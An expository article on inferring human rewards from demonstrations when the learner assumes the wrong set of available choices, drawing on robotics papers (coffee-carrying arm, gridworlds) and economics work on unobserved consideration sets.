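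$$\nabla_\theta \log P(c \mid \theta, C_R) = \beta\Bigl[\varphi(c) - \sum_{c' \in C_R} P(c' \mid \theta, C_R)\,\varphi(c')\Bigr]$$

The rest is a short derivation made here, not a published result. Suppose the learner starts out indifferent, with every weight at zero. All the assumed options are then equally probable, and the sum is their plain average. To find how far the first update moves towards the true weights $\theta^*$, take the dot product of the two. Writing $r^*$ for the true reward,

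$$\theta^* \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P \,\Big|_{\theta = 0} = \beta\Bigl[r^*(c) - \frac{1}{|C_R|}\sum_{c' \in C_R} r^*(c')\Bigr]$$

The first update has a positive component along the true reward exactly when the person's choice is better than the average option in the assumed set. The actual choice set affects this only by limiting what the person can pick.

The log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so if it slopes downwards from zero in the direction of $\theta^*$, it keeps falling in that direction. No positive multiple of the true reward then explains the choice as well as indifference does. With only one feature, the best-fitting weight has the same sign as the first update.

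The table below applies the test to the coffee examples. The last two columns give the probability that a Bayesian learner assigns to the truth. The learner starts with even odds between "wants the coffee kept" and "wants the coffee spilled", with $\beta = 2$ and rewards of plus or minus the fraction of coffee kept.

| Class | Coffee kept by the person (%) | Average of the assumed set (%) | First update | Probability of the truth, assumed set | Probability of the truth, actual set |
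|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 62.5 | Towards the truth | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| A2 | 100 | 41.7 | Towards the truth | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| A3 | 100 | 66.7 | Towards the truth | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B2 | 25 | 50 | Away from it | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| B2, steadier person (actual set 0, 75) | 75 | 50 | Towards the truth | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| B3 | 25 | 62.5 | Away from it | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The Bayesian learner agrees with the test in every row. It must agree when $\beta$ is small, and at any $\beta$ when the assumed rewards are spread symmetrically around their average. When $\beta$ is very large, the result depends on whether the choice is closer to the best assumed option or to the worst.

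In the A classes, the best option available to the person is at least as good as everything in the assumed set, so a person who picks it can't choose something worse than that set's average. If all the assumed options are equally good, the first update has no component along the true reward. In the first two rows, the A1 error lowers the probability of the truth from 0.90 to 0.82 and the A2 error raises it from 0.82 to 0.90, which is the cancellation from the theorem.

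In B3, the person's choice may be the only option that the true and assumed sets share, and every other option in the assumed set may be better. To the learner, the person then appears to pick the worst option. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the person can offer only two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The assumed set contains that path along with others that are all shorter and cross less lava. The learner infers that the person likes lava and likes taking a long time, when in fact the person dislikes both.

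They argue that B2 is milder because the assumed set includes everything the person could do. If the person had at least two options, the set contains something no better than their choice, so barring ties, their choice can't be the worst in the set. That is correct, but a below-average choice is enough to mislead the learner. The coffee novice's demonstration is better than dropping the cup but worse than three other options, and the learner favours the wrong reward.

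The condition about having two options also matters. The shopper who values quantity noticed only the flashy packet, so the actual choice set had one option, which was the worse of the two that the learner assumed. This peanut example, which Freedman and colleagues use to introduce the problem, is therefore a B2 error that reverses the inferred reward.

B2 errors may have done so little damage in the grids partly because the choice sets were random. If options are drawn independently from a large collection in which half the paths are above average, a person with one option has a 50 percent chance of having no above-average path, but with five options the chance is only about 3 percent ($0.5^5$). Real limitations don't remove options at random. An unsteady hand, for example, rules out all the good ways of carrying the cup and leaves the bad ones. Random sets therefore probably understate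 how often a B2 error reverses the inferred reward.

### Right overall, wrong about one feature

The same comparison applies to single features. The first update raises the weight on a feature if the choice has more of it than the assumed average, and lowers it if the choice has less. A learner can therefore move towards the true reward overall while moving one weight in the wrong direction.

This happens in another of Freedman and colleagues' examples, which has the same two poor paths but a B2 assumed set. The learner correctly infers that the person dislikes lava. But the assumed set also contains shorter paths that cross the same amount of lava, so the learner infers that the person chose a longer path because they enjoy extra steps.

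The A classes don't rule this out. Suppose the best path takes a short cut through a little lava, and most of the assumed alternatives go the long way round. This path has the highest true reward but more lava than average, so the first update moves the lava weight the wrong way. That could matter if the learner later has to act somewhere with a lot of lava and no short cuts.

The grids also differ from the derivation because the learner was given the goal's value of 2.0, so it wasn't indifferent at the start. Its average weights paths that reach the goal $e^{2\beta}$ times as much as the others. The test is therefore only an approximate guide to the grid results, and the guarantee for the A classes doesn't strictly apply to the two weights the learner had to infer.

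### The average depends on how the learner counts

Listing some options more than once changes the average. The B2 novice keeps 25 percent of the coffee, while the assumed set averages 50. Adding ten more trajectories that each drop the cup in a slightly different way lowers the average to 17 percent, so the same demonstration now points toward the true reward. The Bayesian learner's probability for the true reward rises from 0.27 to 0.55, although neither the person nor their options have changed.

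An arm can follow almost the same path in infinitely many ways, so real trajectories include many near-duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether such duplicates affect people's choices as strongly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. They showed online participants a small map with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes around it. About 47.5 percent went left. A second group saw the same map with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann formula predicted that only 23 percent would go left, but 41 percent did.

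Bobu and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories surround it. In the test for reversal, this replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which a group of near-identical options counts about as much as one distinct option. The ten extra ways of dropping the cup would then barely change the average.

They also used a real robot arm to measure how much the assumed set of trajectories matters. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, for instance keeping it away from a laptop. The researchers then ran the inference on each demonstration with ten different random samples of trajectories as the assumed set. On the laptop task, the Boltzmann learner's conclusions varied more from sample to sample than the reweighted learner's when the samples had 100 trajectories or fewer. With 300 or more, there was no significant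 difference. But when they pooled the demonstrations of all twelve people, the reweighted learner was less consistent on the smallest samples. They did not know what people truly wanted from the arm, so the test measures consistency, not accuracy.

How the learner counts trajectories also affects how worrying Jonnavittula and Losey's original coffee example is. A learner that counts every feasible trajectory would have a different average from one that lists each possible spill size once. In Gleave and Toyer's model, if a task lasts a fixed number of steps and offers the same actions at each one, an indifferent learner expects the person to pick actions at random. The demonstration then only has to be better than random joystick movements, which would probably spill all the coffee. The novice would likely do better than that, though the learner could still underestimate how much they mind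 a spill.

For chatbots, Zeng and colleagues describe one choice model in which each possible reply starts with a weight equal to its probability under a default model, and the reward adjusts these weights. If the learner starts out indifferent, the average in the test becomes the average quality of the default model's replies. An expert's written answer then moves the learner towards the true reward only if it is better than the default model's average reply.

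## Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

A learner that has to guess a person's choice set will usually guess wrong, so its designer has to decide whether to err toward too many options or too few. Two papers from 2020 give opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set. In their gridworlds, mean regret was highest when the person lacked the best option and the assumed set only partly overlapped the real one. A larger assumed set is more likely to contain everything the person could do, which makes a partial overlap less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest assuming a small set, because people who use assistive robot arms often can't demonstrate what they want.

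### What follows if the person always picks the best option

Jonnavittula and Losey support their advice with four propositions. The first three concern a person who always picks the best option they have, as in the Boltzmann-rational model with infinite $\beta$. The proofs also require that the assumed set include the demonstration and that no reward function give two trajectories the same score. A demonstration then has probability 1 under any reward function that ranks it highest in the assumed set, and probability 0 under every other. Each demonstration therefore rules out some candidate reward functions without changing the relative probabilities of the rest.

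Proposition 1 compares the learner's confidence with that of an ideal learner that knows the actual choice set. The measure is entropy, which is high when a belief is spread over many reward functions and low when it is concentrated on a few. Adding options to the assumed set can stop the demonstration from being the best choice under some reward functions, but can't make it the best choice under any others. The learner therefore rules out at least as many reward functions as the ideal learner and is at least as confident. Removing options makes the learner rule out fewer reward functions, so it is more cautious.

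That proof is based on the number of remaining candidates, and having fewer candidates guarantees lower entropy only if the prior assigns them equal probability. Suppose the prior gives one candidate a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each. Ruling out the most probable candidate raises the entropy from 0.57 bits to 1 bit.

According to Proposition 2, a learner that overestimates the person's options can become certain of a wrong reward. The assumed set may contain a trajectory that the person would have preferred but couldn't produce. The demonstration is then not the best option in the assumed set under the true reward function, so the learner rules that function out. If the demonstration is the best option under some other reward function, the learner keeps that one.

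By Proposition 3, the worst that can happen when the learner assumes too few options is that it learns nothing. If the assumed set contains only the demonstration, the demonstration is the best option under every reward function, so the learner's belief stays at the prior. The same reasoning gives a slightly stronger result. As long as the person really had every assumed option, their choice is the best of those options under the true reward function, so the learner never rules that function out, and the function's probability never falls below its prior value.

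### Waiting for people to show what they can do

A learner could try to avoid the guess by collecting demonstrations until it has seen everything the person can do. Proposition 4 shows why this is slow. People demonstrate what they want, so they rarely show their bad options, and those are the ones the learner needs for comparison. Here the person is a noisy chooser again, with $n$ options whose rewards run from 0 to 1. The chance that a worst option appears at least once in $N$ demonstrations is at most

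$$1 - \left[\frac{n - 2 + e^{\beta}}{n - 1 + e^{\beta}}\right]^{N}$$

The worst option has weight $e^0 = 1$, so its probability is 1 divided by the sum of all the weights. That sum is smallest, at $e^{\beta} + n - 1$, when one option has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. In this most favourable case, the bracket is the chance of not seeing the worst option in a single demonstration.

Jonnavittula and Losey apply the bound to a user who can either tilt the mug or flip it over. With $\beta = 5$, the bracket is 148.4/149.4, and the chance of seeing the mug flipped within 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent. Reaching even odds would take 104 demonstrations. The result depends heavily on how noisy the person is. A noisier person, with $\beta = 2$, would flip the mug within 50 demonstrations 99.8 percent of the time.

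### The coffee example in numbers

Their joystick user wants to keep the cup upright but can only spill 75 percent of the coffee or all of it, and demonstrates spilling 75 percent. The learner initially gives equal probability to two possible rewards, "keep upright", which equals minus the fraction spilled, and "spill", which equals plus that fraction. With $\beta = 4$, the result depends on the assumed choice set as follows.

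| Assumed set (% spilled) | Compared with the actual set | Probability of "keep upright" | Probability of "spill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Subset | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75, 100 | Identical | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 50, 75, 100 | Superset | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | Superset | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | Superset | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | Partial overlap | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the fifth row, the demonstration has weight $e^{-3}$ under "keep upright", out of a total of $1 + e^{-1} + e^{-2} + e^{-3} + e^{-4} \approx 1.57$, so its probability is 0.032. Under "spill", it has weight $e^{3} \approx 20.1$ out of about 85.8, so its probability is 0.234. The second probability is 7.39 times the first, so the learner's probability for "spill" is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88.

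If the learner assumes one extra option, spilling half, it learns nothing from the demonstration, and with two extra options it draws the opposite conclusion. With the full set of five, the odds on "spill" are $e^{\beta/2}$ to 1, so they grow without limit as the learner assumes the person is more reliable. Proposition 2 doesn't strictly cover this case, since spilling 75 percent isn't the best of the five options under either hypothesis, but the learner's belief still approaches certainty in the wrong hypothesis.

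Repetition widens the gap between the learners. After five identical demonstrations, the learner with the true set gives "keep upright" a probability of 0.993, and the learner with all five options gives "spill" a probability above 0.9999. The learner that assumed the demonstration was the only option stays at 0.5 no matter how many times the user repeats it.

A learner that learns nothing can also act badly. If it averages the two rewards at even odds, every amount of spilling scores zero, so it has no reason to prefer one way of carrying the cup. If it picked at random among the five outcomes, it would spill half the coffee on average. The learner that is 88 percent sure of "spill" would spill all of it, and the one with the true choice set would spill none. Staying at the prior is safest when the robot can respond to its uncertainty by asking a question or handing back control.

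### Why both recommendations can be right

Freedman and colleagues compare a superset with a partial overlap, while Jonnavittula and Losey compare a superset with a true subset. The gridworld results give little reason to prefer supersets over subsets, because mean regret was close to zero either way when both sets contained the best option.

Which options the learner gets wrong matters more than how many it assumes. The learner loses information when it leaves out an option the person had. But if it adds an option that the person lacked and that is better than what they chose, it can treat the choice as evidence against the true reward.

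Assuming a superset of the person's options is therefore harmless, or even useful, when the person could reach the best option. Suppose a skilled user can spill nothing or everything, and spills nothing. A learner gives "keep upright" a probability of 0.98 whether it assumes the true set or the full set of five options. If the user could instead spill only 0 or 25 percent, the true set would give 0.73 and the full set would still give 0.98, because the extra options are all worse than what the user did and the learner treats them as options the user rejected. A learner that assumed the demonstration was the only option would stay at 0.5 in both cases, learning nothing from an informative demonstration.

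When the best option is out of reach, the same full set gives 0.88 for "spill". Designers have reason to follow Freedman and colleagues if they know their users are skilled, and Jonnavittula and Losey if they are building robot arms for novices or people with disabilities.

The advice to assume few options holds only if the person really had those options. In the last row of the coffee example's table, the learner assumes one option fewer than the full set and gets the worst result of all, because it leaves out the option the user avoided and keeps three that the user couldn't manage. Freedman and colleagues warn about this kind of partial overlap, which a designer can create by trimming a large set carelessly.

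A learner can also misjudge how much a person's behaviour is meant to teach. A "literal" person just tries to do the task, while a "pedagogic" one picks whatever will be most informative to the learner. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Milli and Dragan showed in 2020 that a learner that takes a literal person to be pedagogic always does worse than one that makes the reverse mistake. Reading too much into behaviour was the worse error there, as it is for the joystick user.

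### The papers disagree about confidence

Freedman and colleagues also measured how assuming the wrong choice set changes the learner's confidence. They took the entropy of the belief formed with the correct set and subtracted the entropy of the belief formed with the wrong one, so a positive number means overconfidence. The mean was +0.256 when the assumed set was a subset of the actual one and −0.256 when it was a superset. By their account, assuming too few options makes the learner overconfident and assuming too many makes it underconfident, which is the opposite of Proposition 1.

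A few odd trials can't explain this, because the middle half of the subset results ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. In the hand-built fifth grid, where the assumed set was a superset, the entropy change was −0.614, which has the same sign as the change for the random supersets.

In both papers' theory the person picks the best option, but the gridworld learner keeps $\beta$ fixed, while Jonnavittula and Losey let it go to infinity. This difference could matter because, with a finite $\beta$, a smaller set can make a learner more confident. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and a user who could spill 0, 25 or 100 percent spills nothing. With the true set, the learner gives "keep upright" a probability of 0.85. If it leaves out the 25 percent option, the probability rises to 0.88. Spilling a quarter is nearly as good as spilling nothing, so including that option makes the choice look less decisive.

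This can't be a general rule, though. A learner that assumes the demonstration was the only option stays at its prior for any value of $\beta$, so the most extreme subset never produces overconfidence. The gridworld learner had a uniform prior, which has the highest possible entropy, so the entropy change would be zero or negative by Freedman and colleagues' measure. Supersets can go either way, and the coffee table includes both cases. Adding the 50 percent option to the true set moves the learner from 0.73 to complete uncertainty, while adding all three missing options moves it to 0.88 in the wrong direction.

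Freedman and colleagues note that the theorem about cancelling errors applies to entropy as well as regret, but it implies only that the subset and superset averages cancel, without predicting which is positive. Jonnavittula and Losey used finite values of $\beta$ in their simulations, described below, and still found that supersets led to overconfidence, so a finite $\beta$ is not enough to explain the gridworld result. The randomly drawn choice sets might be responsible. Subtracting in the reverse order would also produce exactly these signs. The published numbers don't distinguish between these explanations, and for now a designer can't use a learner's confidence to tell whether its assumed set is too large or too small.

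### Building a small set from the demonstration

Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm starts with an assumed choice set of only the person's demonstrations. It then adds three kinds of variant that the person could plausibly have produced, on the principle that someone who managed a given trajectory could also have managed a similar or simpler one.

- *Noisy* variants are small random deformations of the demonstration, such as a user might produce by pressing the joystick up when they meant right.
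- *Sparse* variants use less input. If $U$ is a sequence of joystick commands and $g(U)$ the trajectory it produces, the algorithm looks for the $U$ that minimises $\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \|U\|_1^2$. The first term keeps the variant close to the demonstration $\xi$, and the second penalises the total amount of input.
- *Consistent* variants change the input less often. They minimise $\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \|u^t - u^{t-1}\|^2$, where $u^t$ is the command at time $t$, so the user mostly holds the joystick still.

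The learner then applies the ordinary Boltzmann formula with this set in the denominator.

Noisy variants alone would not help the coffee learner much. If random wobbles turn a 75 percent spill into 70 or 80 percent equally often, the assumed set is 70, 75 and 80 percent, and the learner stays at 0.5. The user's limits determined how much coffee they spilled, so nearby trajectories spill both more and less. A simpler variant, in which the user makes fewer of the corrections that kept the cup from flipping, would spill all the coffee. Including it adds 100 percent to the set and gives the correct answer of 0.73.

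The weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully, and Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that such settings may have to be tuned for each environment. With a very large $\lambda$, the sparsest input is no input, so the cup never leaves the table and never spills. A learner that scored only spilling would then compare 75 percent with 0 and give "spill" a probability of 0.95. The propositions also require the assumed set to be a true subset, which isn't guaranteed because the variants are guesses about what the person can do.

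### The simulations and the user study

The researchers tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks that each limit what the person can see or do. In one, the person steers a point towards a goal and wants to avoid lava but can only see a short distance. In two others, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a craft on the moon, the person can't change their input quickly. In the last, three race cars move through an obstacle course at once, and the person can control only one at a time. The learner chose among a few hand-written reward functions.

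The algorithm was compared with an ideal learner given the actual choice set, a standard Bayesian learner that assumed the person could do anything, and a learner that used only noisy variants. Across simulated people of varying reliability, the standard learner was more confident than the ideal one, while the algorithm and the noisy-variants learner, which both used small choice sets, were more cautious. The algorithm correctly inferred what the simulated people wanted even though their demonstrations were flawed.

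In the user study, ten students used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint arm in three tasks. In the first, they dropped rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle that the arm had to rotate around, though the joystick only moved the hand's position. In the second, they stacked a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, they carried a cup of coffee with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm crossed the table. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task, and all three learners used the same demonstrations.

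The standard learner reproduced what the students had done, including the spills. The learner with noisy variants did not infer what they intended, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The full algorithm came closest to the true reward weights and had the lowest regret, measured in this study against the best possible trajectory. The students also preferred it in a survey, and one called it the only method they would trust.

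Every task in the study put the desired behaviour out of the students' reach, where assuming a small choice set should do better. A fair test of the wider advice would include tasks that some people can do well, where the theory predicts that the cautious learner gives up useful information. The participants were also ten students from one university, who differ greatly from the disabled and elderly users the researchers have in mind.

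### What later researchers did with the idea

Losey's group has not always used small choice sets. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, kept the noisy variants and dropped the simpler ones. They train a neural network to score each demonstration above random smooth deformations of it, one pair at a time. They generate no deformations for rankings, because the person compares only the trajectories shown. With six pieces of feedback from each of 15 simulated people, a learner that combined demonstrations, corrections and rankings had lower regret than three methods that also started without known features. It did about as well as a Bayesian method that was told the relevant features in advance. But the approach assumes near-optimal demonstrations, so it doesn't account for the novice in the coffee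 example.

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, went back to summing over every possible trajectory. They list the 2020 algorithm among several ways to approximate that sum by sampling, so they treat a disagreement about what people can do as a question of computation. Their method proposes a new reward function, generates a trajectory that a person with that reward might have chosen, and uses it to cancel the denominators that the learner can't calculate. In three simulated tasks with 100 simulated people each, it recovered the reward more accurately than the sampling approach. But the simulated people chose from all trajectories, so the simulations tested the calculation, not the effect of assuming the wrong choice set.

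The same paper shows that leaving out the denominator, as Bıyık and colleagues did, is rarely safe. When rewards are weighted sums of features and the weight vector has a fixed length, the denominator is the same for every candidate reward only if the features of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, which is rare in real tasks. In a cup-carrying example, one candidate reward gives every angle a score of −5 or lower, and the other never gives a score below −1.6. A learner that ignores the denominator therefore favours the second whatever the person demonstrates. This shortcut also produced the highest learner error in all three simulated tasks.

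Other methods try to do without the choice set. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) allows the person's available actions to be an unknown subset of the robot's. The learner ignores which actions the person took and rewards progress towards the goal, treating later states in a demonstration as closer to success. It then estimates values for states that only the robot has visited, if they lie between states it can already score with confidence. In a grid where the demonstrator could only move along rows and columns, the robot found the diagonal shortcut. In a test with a real robot arm, whose joystick moved it along one axis at a time, the arm picked up an object in 12 seconds with this method and 100 seconds when it copied the demonstrations.

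This works for tasks where only reaching the goal matters. Li and colleagues assume that the demonstrator reaches the right goal by an inefficient route. If the joystick novice delivers a cup that is three quarters empty, a learner that makes this assumption would count that final state as success.

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) have a robot copy behaviour without inferring a reward. The robot treats every action within a radius $\Delta$ of the demonstrated one as something the person may have meant, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey treat nearby alternatives as options the person turned down. The robot then learns the policy that explains the whole dataset most simply while staying within $\Delta$ of each demonstrated action. At $\Delta = 0$ it copies every mistake, and at a very large $\Delta$ any consistent behaviour fits, however little it resembles the demonstrations.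 As rules of thumb, Sagheb and Losey recommend a radius of 0.2 for experts and up to 0.5 for novices, with actions scaled to a unit sphere.

The designer could instead try to find out what the person can do. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies this for two robots that carry an object together, one of which has an unknown physical limit. If the limited robot never takes an action, that action may be impossible for it or just unnecessary. Its partner's behaviour helps distinguish the two, because the partner has to compensate for a real limit to keep the object on course. This inference relies on the robots sharing a task objective. A learner that knows neither the person's goal nor their limits has a harder problem, because a spilled cup could be evidence about either.

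A robot could also ask the person about suspicious choice sets, as Freedman and colleagues proposed. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* does something similar. It explains which features of the task the demonstrations left unclear, and the person responds with extra demonstrations aimed at those features. That could help someone who overlooked an option, like the shopper who missed the plain packet of peanuts. It would help the joystick novice less, since the novice already knows what a level cup looks like but can't keep it level.

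## What have economists learned from choices among options people did not all consider?

Economists who estimate tastes from sales data have the same problem as the robot watching the joystick novice. They can see which computer or insurance policy someone bought, but not which others the buyer looked at. They have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and many of their results apply directly to a learner because their multinomial logit is the same as the Boltzmann formula. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) describes two main approaches. One averages over all the sets a person might have considered, and the other uses a smaller set of options that the person must have considered.

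### Averaging over the possible sets

Charles Manski proposed the averaging approach in 1977. A person first ends up with some choice set $C$ and then picks from it, so the probability of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r) = \sum_{C \,\ni\, c} P(C)\,P(c \mid r, C)$$

The sum runs over every set that contains $c$. $P(C)$ is the probability that the person considered exactly that set, and the second factor is the usual Boltzmann probability.

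This helps in the joystick example, where the novice spills 75 percent of the coffee. The learner starts with even odds on "keep upright" and "spill", with $\beta = 4$. The table gives the probability the learner assigns to "keep upright" when it treats several choice sets as equally likely and assumes the novice had the same set every time.

| Sets the learner thinks possible (% spilled) | After one demonstration | After five identical ones |
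|---|---|---|
| {75, 100} | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| {0, 25, 50, 75, 100} | 0.12 | below 0.0001 |
| Either of these | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Either of these, or {75} alone | 0.54 | 0.55 |

In the third row, the learner gets the right answer without knowing the choice set. Someone who wanted the cup upright and could have kept it level would hardly ever spill 75 percent, so the spill is also evidence that the novice's options were limited.

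The last row shows the weakness of the approach. If the novice had no alternative, the demonstration was certain under either reward, and no other explanation fits repeated behaviour as well. So with more demonstrations, the learner's probability moves back towards 0.5. Economists would say that the reward is not *identified*, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would determine it. The learner needs other information about $P(C)$.

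The number of sets is a further obstacle because it doubles with each added option. Ten products already give 1,023 non-empty sets.

### A sample of the true set is enough

McFadden (1978), in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, wanted to estimate what people look for in a home, but a city has too many dwellings to list. He showed that a researcher can use a small sample of them, because of a property of the logit formula:

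$$\frac{P(i \mid C)}{P(j \mid C)} = \frac{e^{\beta r(i)}}{e^{\beta r(j)}}$$

The denominators cancel, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the set. Economists call this *independence from irrelevant alternatives*.

Suppose a person picks $i$ from the true set $C$, and the researcher then draws a smaller set $D$ that contains $i$. Let $\pi(D \mid i)$ be the probability of drawing $D$ after seeing that choice. By Bayes' rule, among all the cases in which the researcher ends up with $D$, the fraction in which the person chose $i$ is

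$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{\pi(D \mid i)\,e^{\beta r(i)}}{\sum_{j \in D} \pi(D \mid j)\,e^{\beta r(j)}}$$

The $\pi$ terms cancel if the researcher would have been equally likely to draw $D$ whichever of its members the person had chosen, a condition McFadden calls *uniform conditioning*. This leaves the ordinary Boltzmann formula with $D$ in place of $C$, and the estimates approach the true tastes as the number of choices grows. A simple way to meet the condition is to pair each chosen home with one other drawn at random from the rest of $C$, which turns every choice into a pairwise comparison.

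When the $\pi$ terms differ, the researcher can correct for them by adding $\ln \pi(D \mid j)$ to $\beta r(j)$. This works only if $D$ could have been drawn whichever of its options the person chose, a condition McFadden calls *positive conditioning*. With sampling, each choice rules out fewer alternatives, so the researcher needs more choices for the same precision.

The theorem also depends on the logit formula being right. Guevara and Ben-Akiva warn that this assumption is easily violated in large choice sets, where neighbouring homes share qualities the researcher can't see. Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem with robot trajectories when they added near-duplicate routes to a map.

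### Options the person never considered

The theorem does not apply if $D$ contains an option outside the person's actual choice set. The person had no chance of picking that option, so its odds against the others are zero, regardless of the rewards.

Crawford and colleagues calculate the size of the error. The learner's estimate of the probability of the observed choice is the true probability multiplied by the chance that the person would have picked one of their real options if offered the whole assumed set. For the novice who could spill only 75 or 100 percent, and a learner that assumes all five options, this chance is 0.04 under "keep upright" and 0.87 under "spill". The learner penalizes the true reward, "keep upright", much more because that reward makes the added options attractive.

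They also simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. Everyone gave the same weight, 2, to a single feature. The researcher assumed that everyone always had all five options.

| Who lacked what | Average estimate of the weight (truth = 2) |
|---|---|
| Nobody lacked anything | 2.01 |
| 10% of people lacked one random option | 1.78 |
| 50% lacked one random option | 1.28 |
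| 30% lacked three random options | 0.86 |
| 10% lacked their favourite, which was much better than the next best | 1.26 |

Removing the favourite option from a tenth of the people harmed the estimates about as much as removing a random option from half of them. This fits the earlier finding that the harmful mistake is to assume people have good options that they actually lack. None of the estimates changed sign, but at least half the people in every scenario had the full set of options. A group made up entirely of joystick novices would be a much harder case.

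Letting tastes vary between people did not solve the problem. In the last scenario, a model with varying tastes got the average weight right but estimated a standard deviation of 0.89 across people, when the true figure was zero. The apparent variation in tastes came from differences in the options people could choose.

### Building a safe subset from past choices

A researcher who cannot see the true choice set can use McFadden's theorem only with options that are certain to be in it. Crawford and colleagues take these options, which they call a *sufficient set*, from other observed choices. If a shopper's choice set stays the same, it must contain everything the shopper ever bought. If it can only grow, it contains everything bought so far. If a group of people face the same options, anything one of them bought was available to the others. Each rule fails if its assumption about choice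 sets is wrong, for instance if a shop stops stocking a product.

In simulations like those above, assuming that everyone chose from the full set gave errors of 11 to 36 percent when 10 to 50 percent of people lacked one random option. Using sufficient sets kept the error to about 1 percent.

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) published a correction that fixed a flaw in the original definition. Suppose a shopper buys product 1 and then product 2. The original rule for a stable set treated this as a choice among four sequences: 1-1, 1-2, 2-1 and 2-2. But if the shopper had bought product 1 twice, the rule would have produced a set containing only 1-1. The four-sequence set could arise only from 1-2 or 2-1, which violates uniform conditioning. The corrected set contains only 1-2 and 2-1.

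That correction discards a lot of information. If neither product changed between the two purchases, buying product 1 and then product 2 is as good as the reverse under every reward, so the shopper's order can't be used to infer the reward. The corrected rule for a growing set usually keeps even less information. It compares each repeat purchase with everything the shopper had bought before, but skips the first purchase of any product. It therefore excludes a shopper who buys product 1 and then product 2, even if prices changed in between.

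Crawford and colleagues applied the growing-set rule to purchases of chocolate bars. The average price coefficient was −1.74 when they assumed people chose among all the products, and −0.60 when they assumed people chose only among bars they had bought in the previous 12 months. A one-standard-deviation increase in advertising appeared to make a bar worth 52.5 pence more to buyers under the first assumption and 25.9 pence more under the second, when the average bar cost 58 pence. Nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimates are closer.

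Comparing estimates from a larger and a smaller choice set can test whether people considered every option in the larger one. If they did, the estimates should differ only by chance. For about two thirds of the sample, the price estimates from the complete set and from all past purchases differed at the 1 percent significance level. A robot's designer could run the same check by shrinking the assumed set and seeing whether the inferred reward changes.

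### Separating attention from taste

Researchers who use sufficient sets don't need to determine what people considered. To determine that, a researcher needs something that affects attention and taste differently. Goeree (2008) used advertising in *Limited Information and Advertising in the U.S. Personal Computer Industry*. As Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, her model assumes that advertisements affect which computers a buyer knows about but not how much the buyer likes them, and that a computer's features affect liking but not awareness. Under these assumptions, any extra sales that follow an advertising campaign must come from awareness.

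Goeree estimated that computer manufacturers charged 19 percent more than their production costs. According to Goeree, models that assume buyers know every product predict markups only a quarter as large, because they overestimate how sensitive buyers are to price. If advertising also makes people want a computer more, her method counts part of that effect as awareness. Crawford and colleagues say her formula can also bias the estimates because it gives some probability to every combination of products, including combinations that a particular buyer could never have faced.

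In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) allow any feature to affect both attention and taste. They rely on a symmetry in how people respond to prices. Suppose 20 percent of policyholders review their insurance each year and half of those move to a rival plan, so 10 percent switch. If a price cut on the rival plan raises the share of reviewers who move to 60 percent, 12 percent of policyholders switch. An equal price rise on the old plan changes the price gap by the same amount, so 12 percent should again switch if the same share of people review their plans. But if the price rise raises that share to 30 percent, 18 percent switch.

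The ratio of 18 to 12 shows that attention rose by half. In general, if $\mu$ is the probability of reviewing, $p_0$ and $s_0$ are the old plan's price and market share, and $p_j$ and $s_j$ are the rival's,

$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right]$$

This gives the change in attention but not its level. If attention had risen from 40 to 60 percent, and the share of reviewers who move had risen from 25 to 30 percent, the switching rates would again be 10, 12 and 18 percent. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl fix the level by assuming that everyone would review their plan if it became expensive enough. If attention follows a logistic formula, two observed prices are enough. The method also assumes that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to those on taste. If attention doesn't respond to prices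 or other features, the responses are symmetric and the method detects no inattention, however many plans people ignore.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method in a laboratory experiment where they controlled the choice sets. Each of 149 Yale students made 50 choices from random subsets of ten bookstore goods, and received one of their picks at its quoted price. Expensive goods were shown more often. A model that assumed all ten goods were always on offer estimated a price coefficient of −0.05, compared with −0.17 for a model that used the actual subsets. Without data on the subsets, their method estimated −0.20 or −0.16, depending on how they fitted it.

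The full-set model also reversed some preferences. It scored the first product well below the tenth, at −1.41, because students rarely had the chance to choose it. When the model used the actual subsets, the product scored +0.37. The new method also gave it a positive score, though with wide margins of error. The researchers generated the subsets with the same kind of attention model they later fitted, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when that model is wrong.

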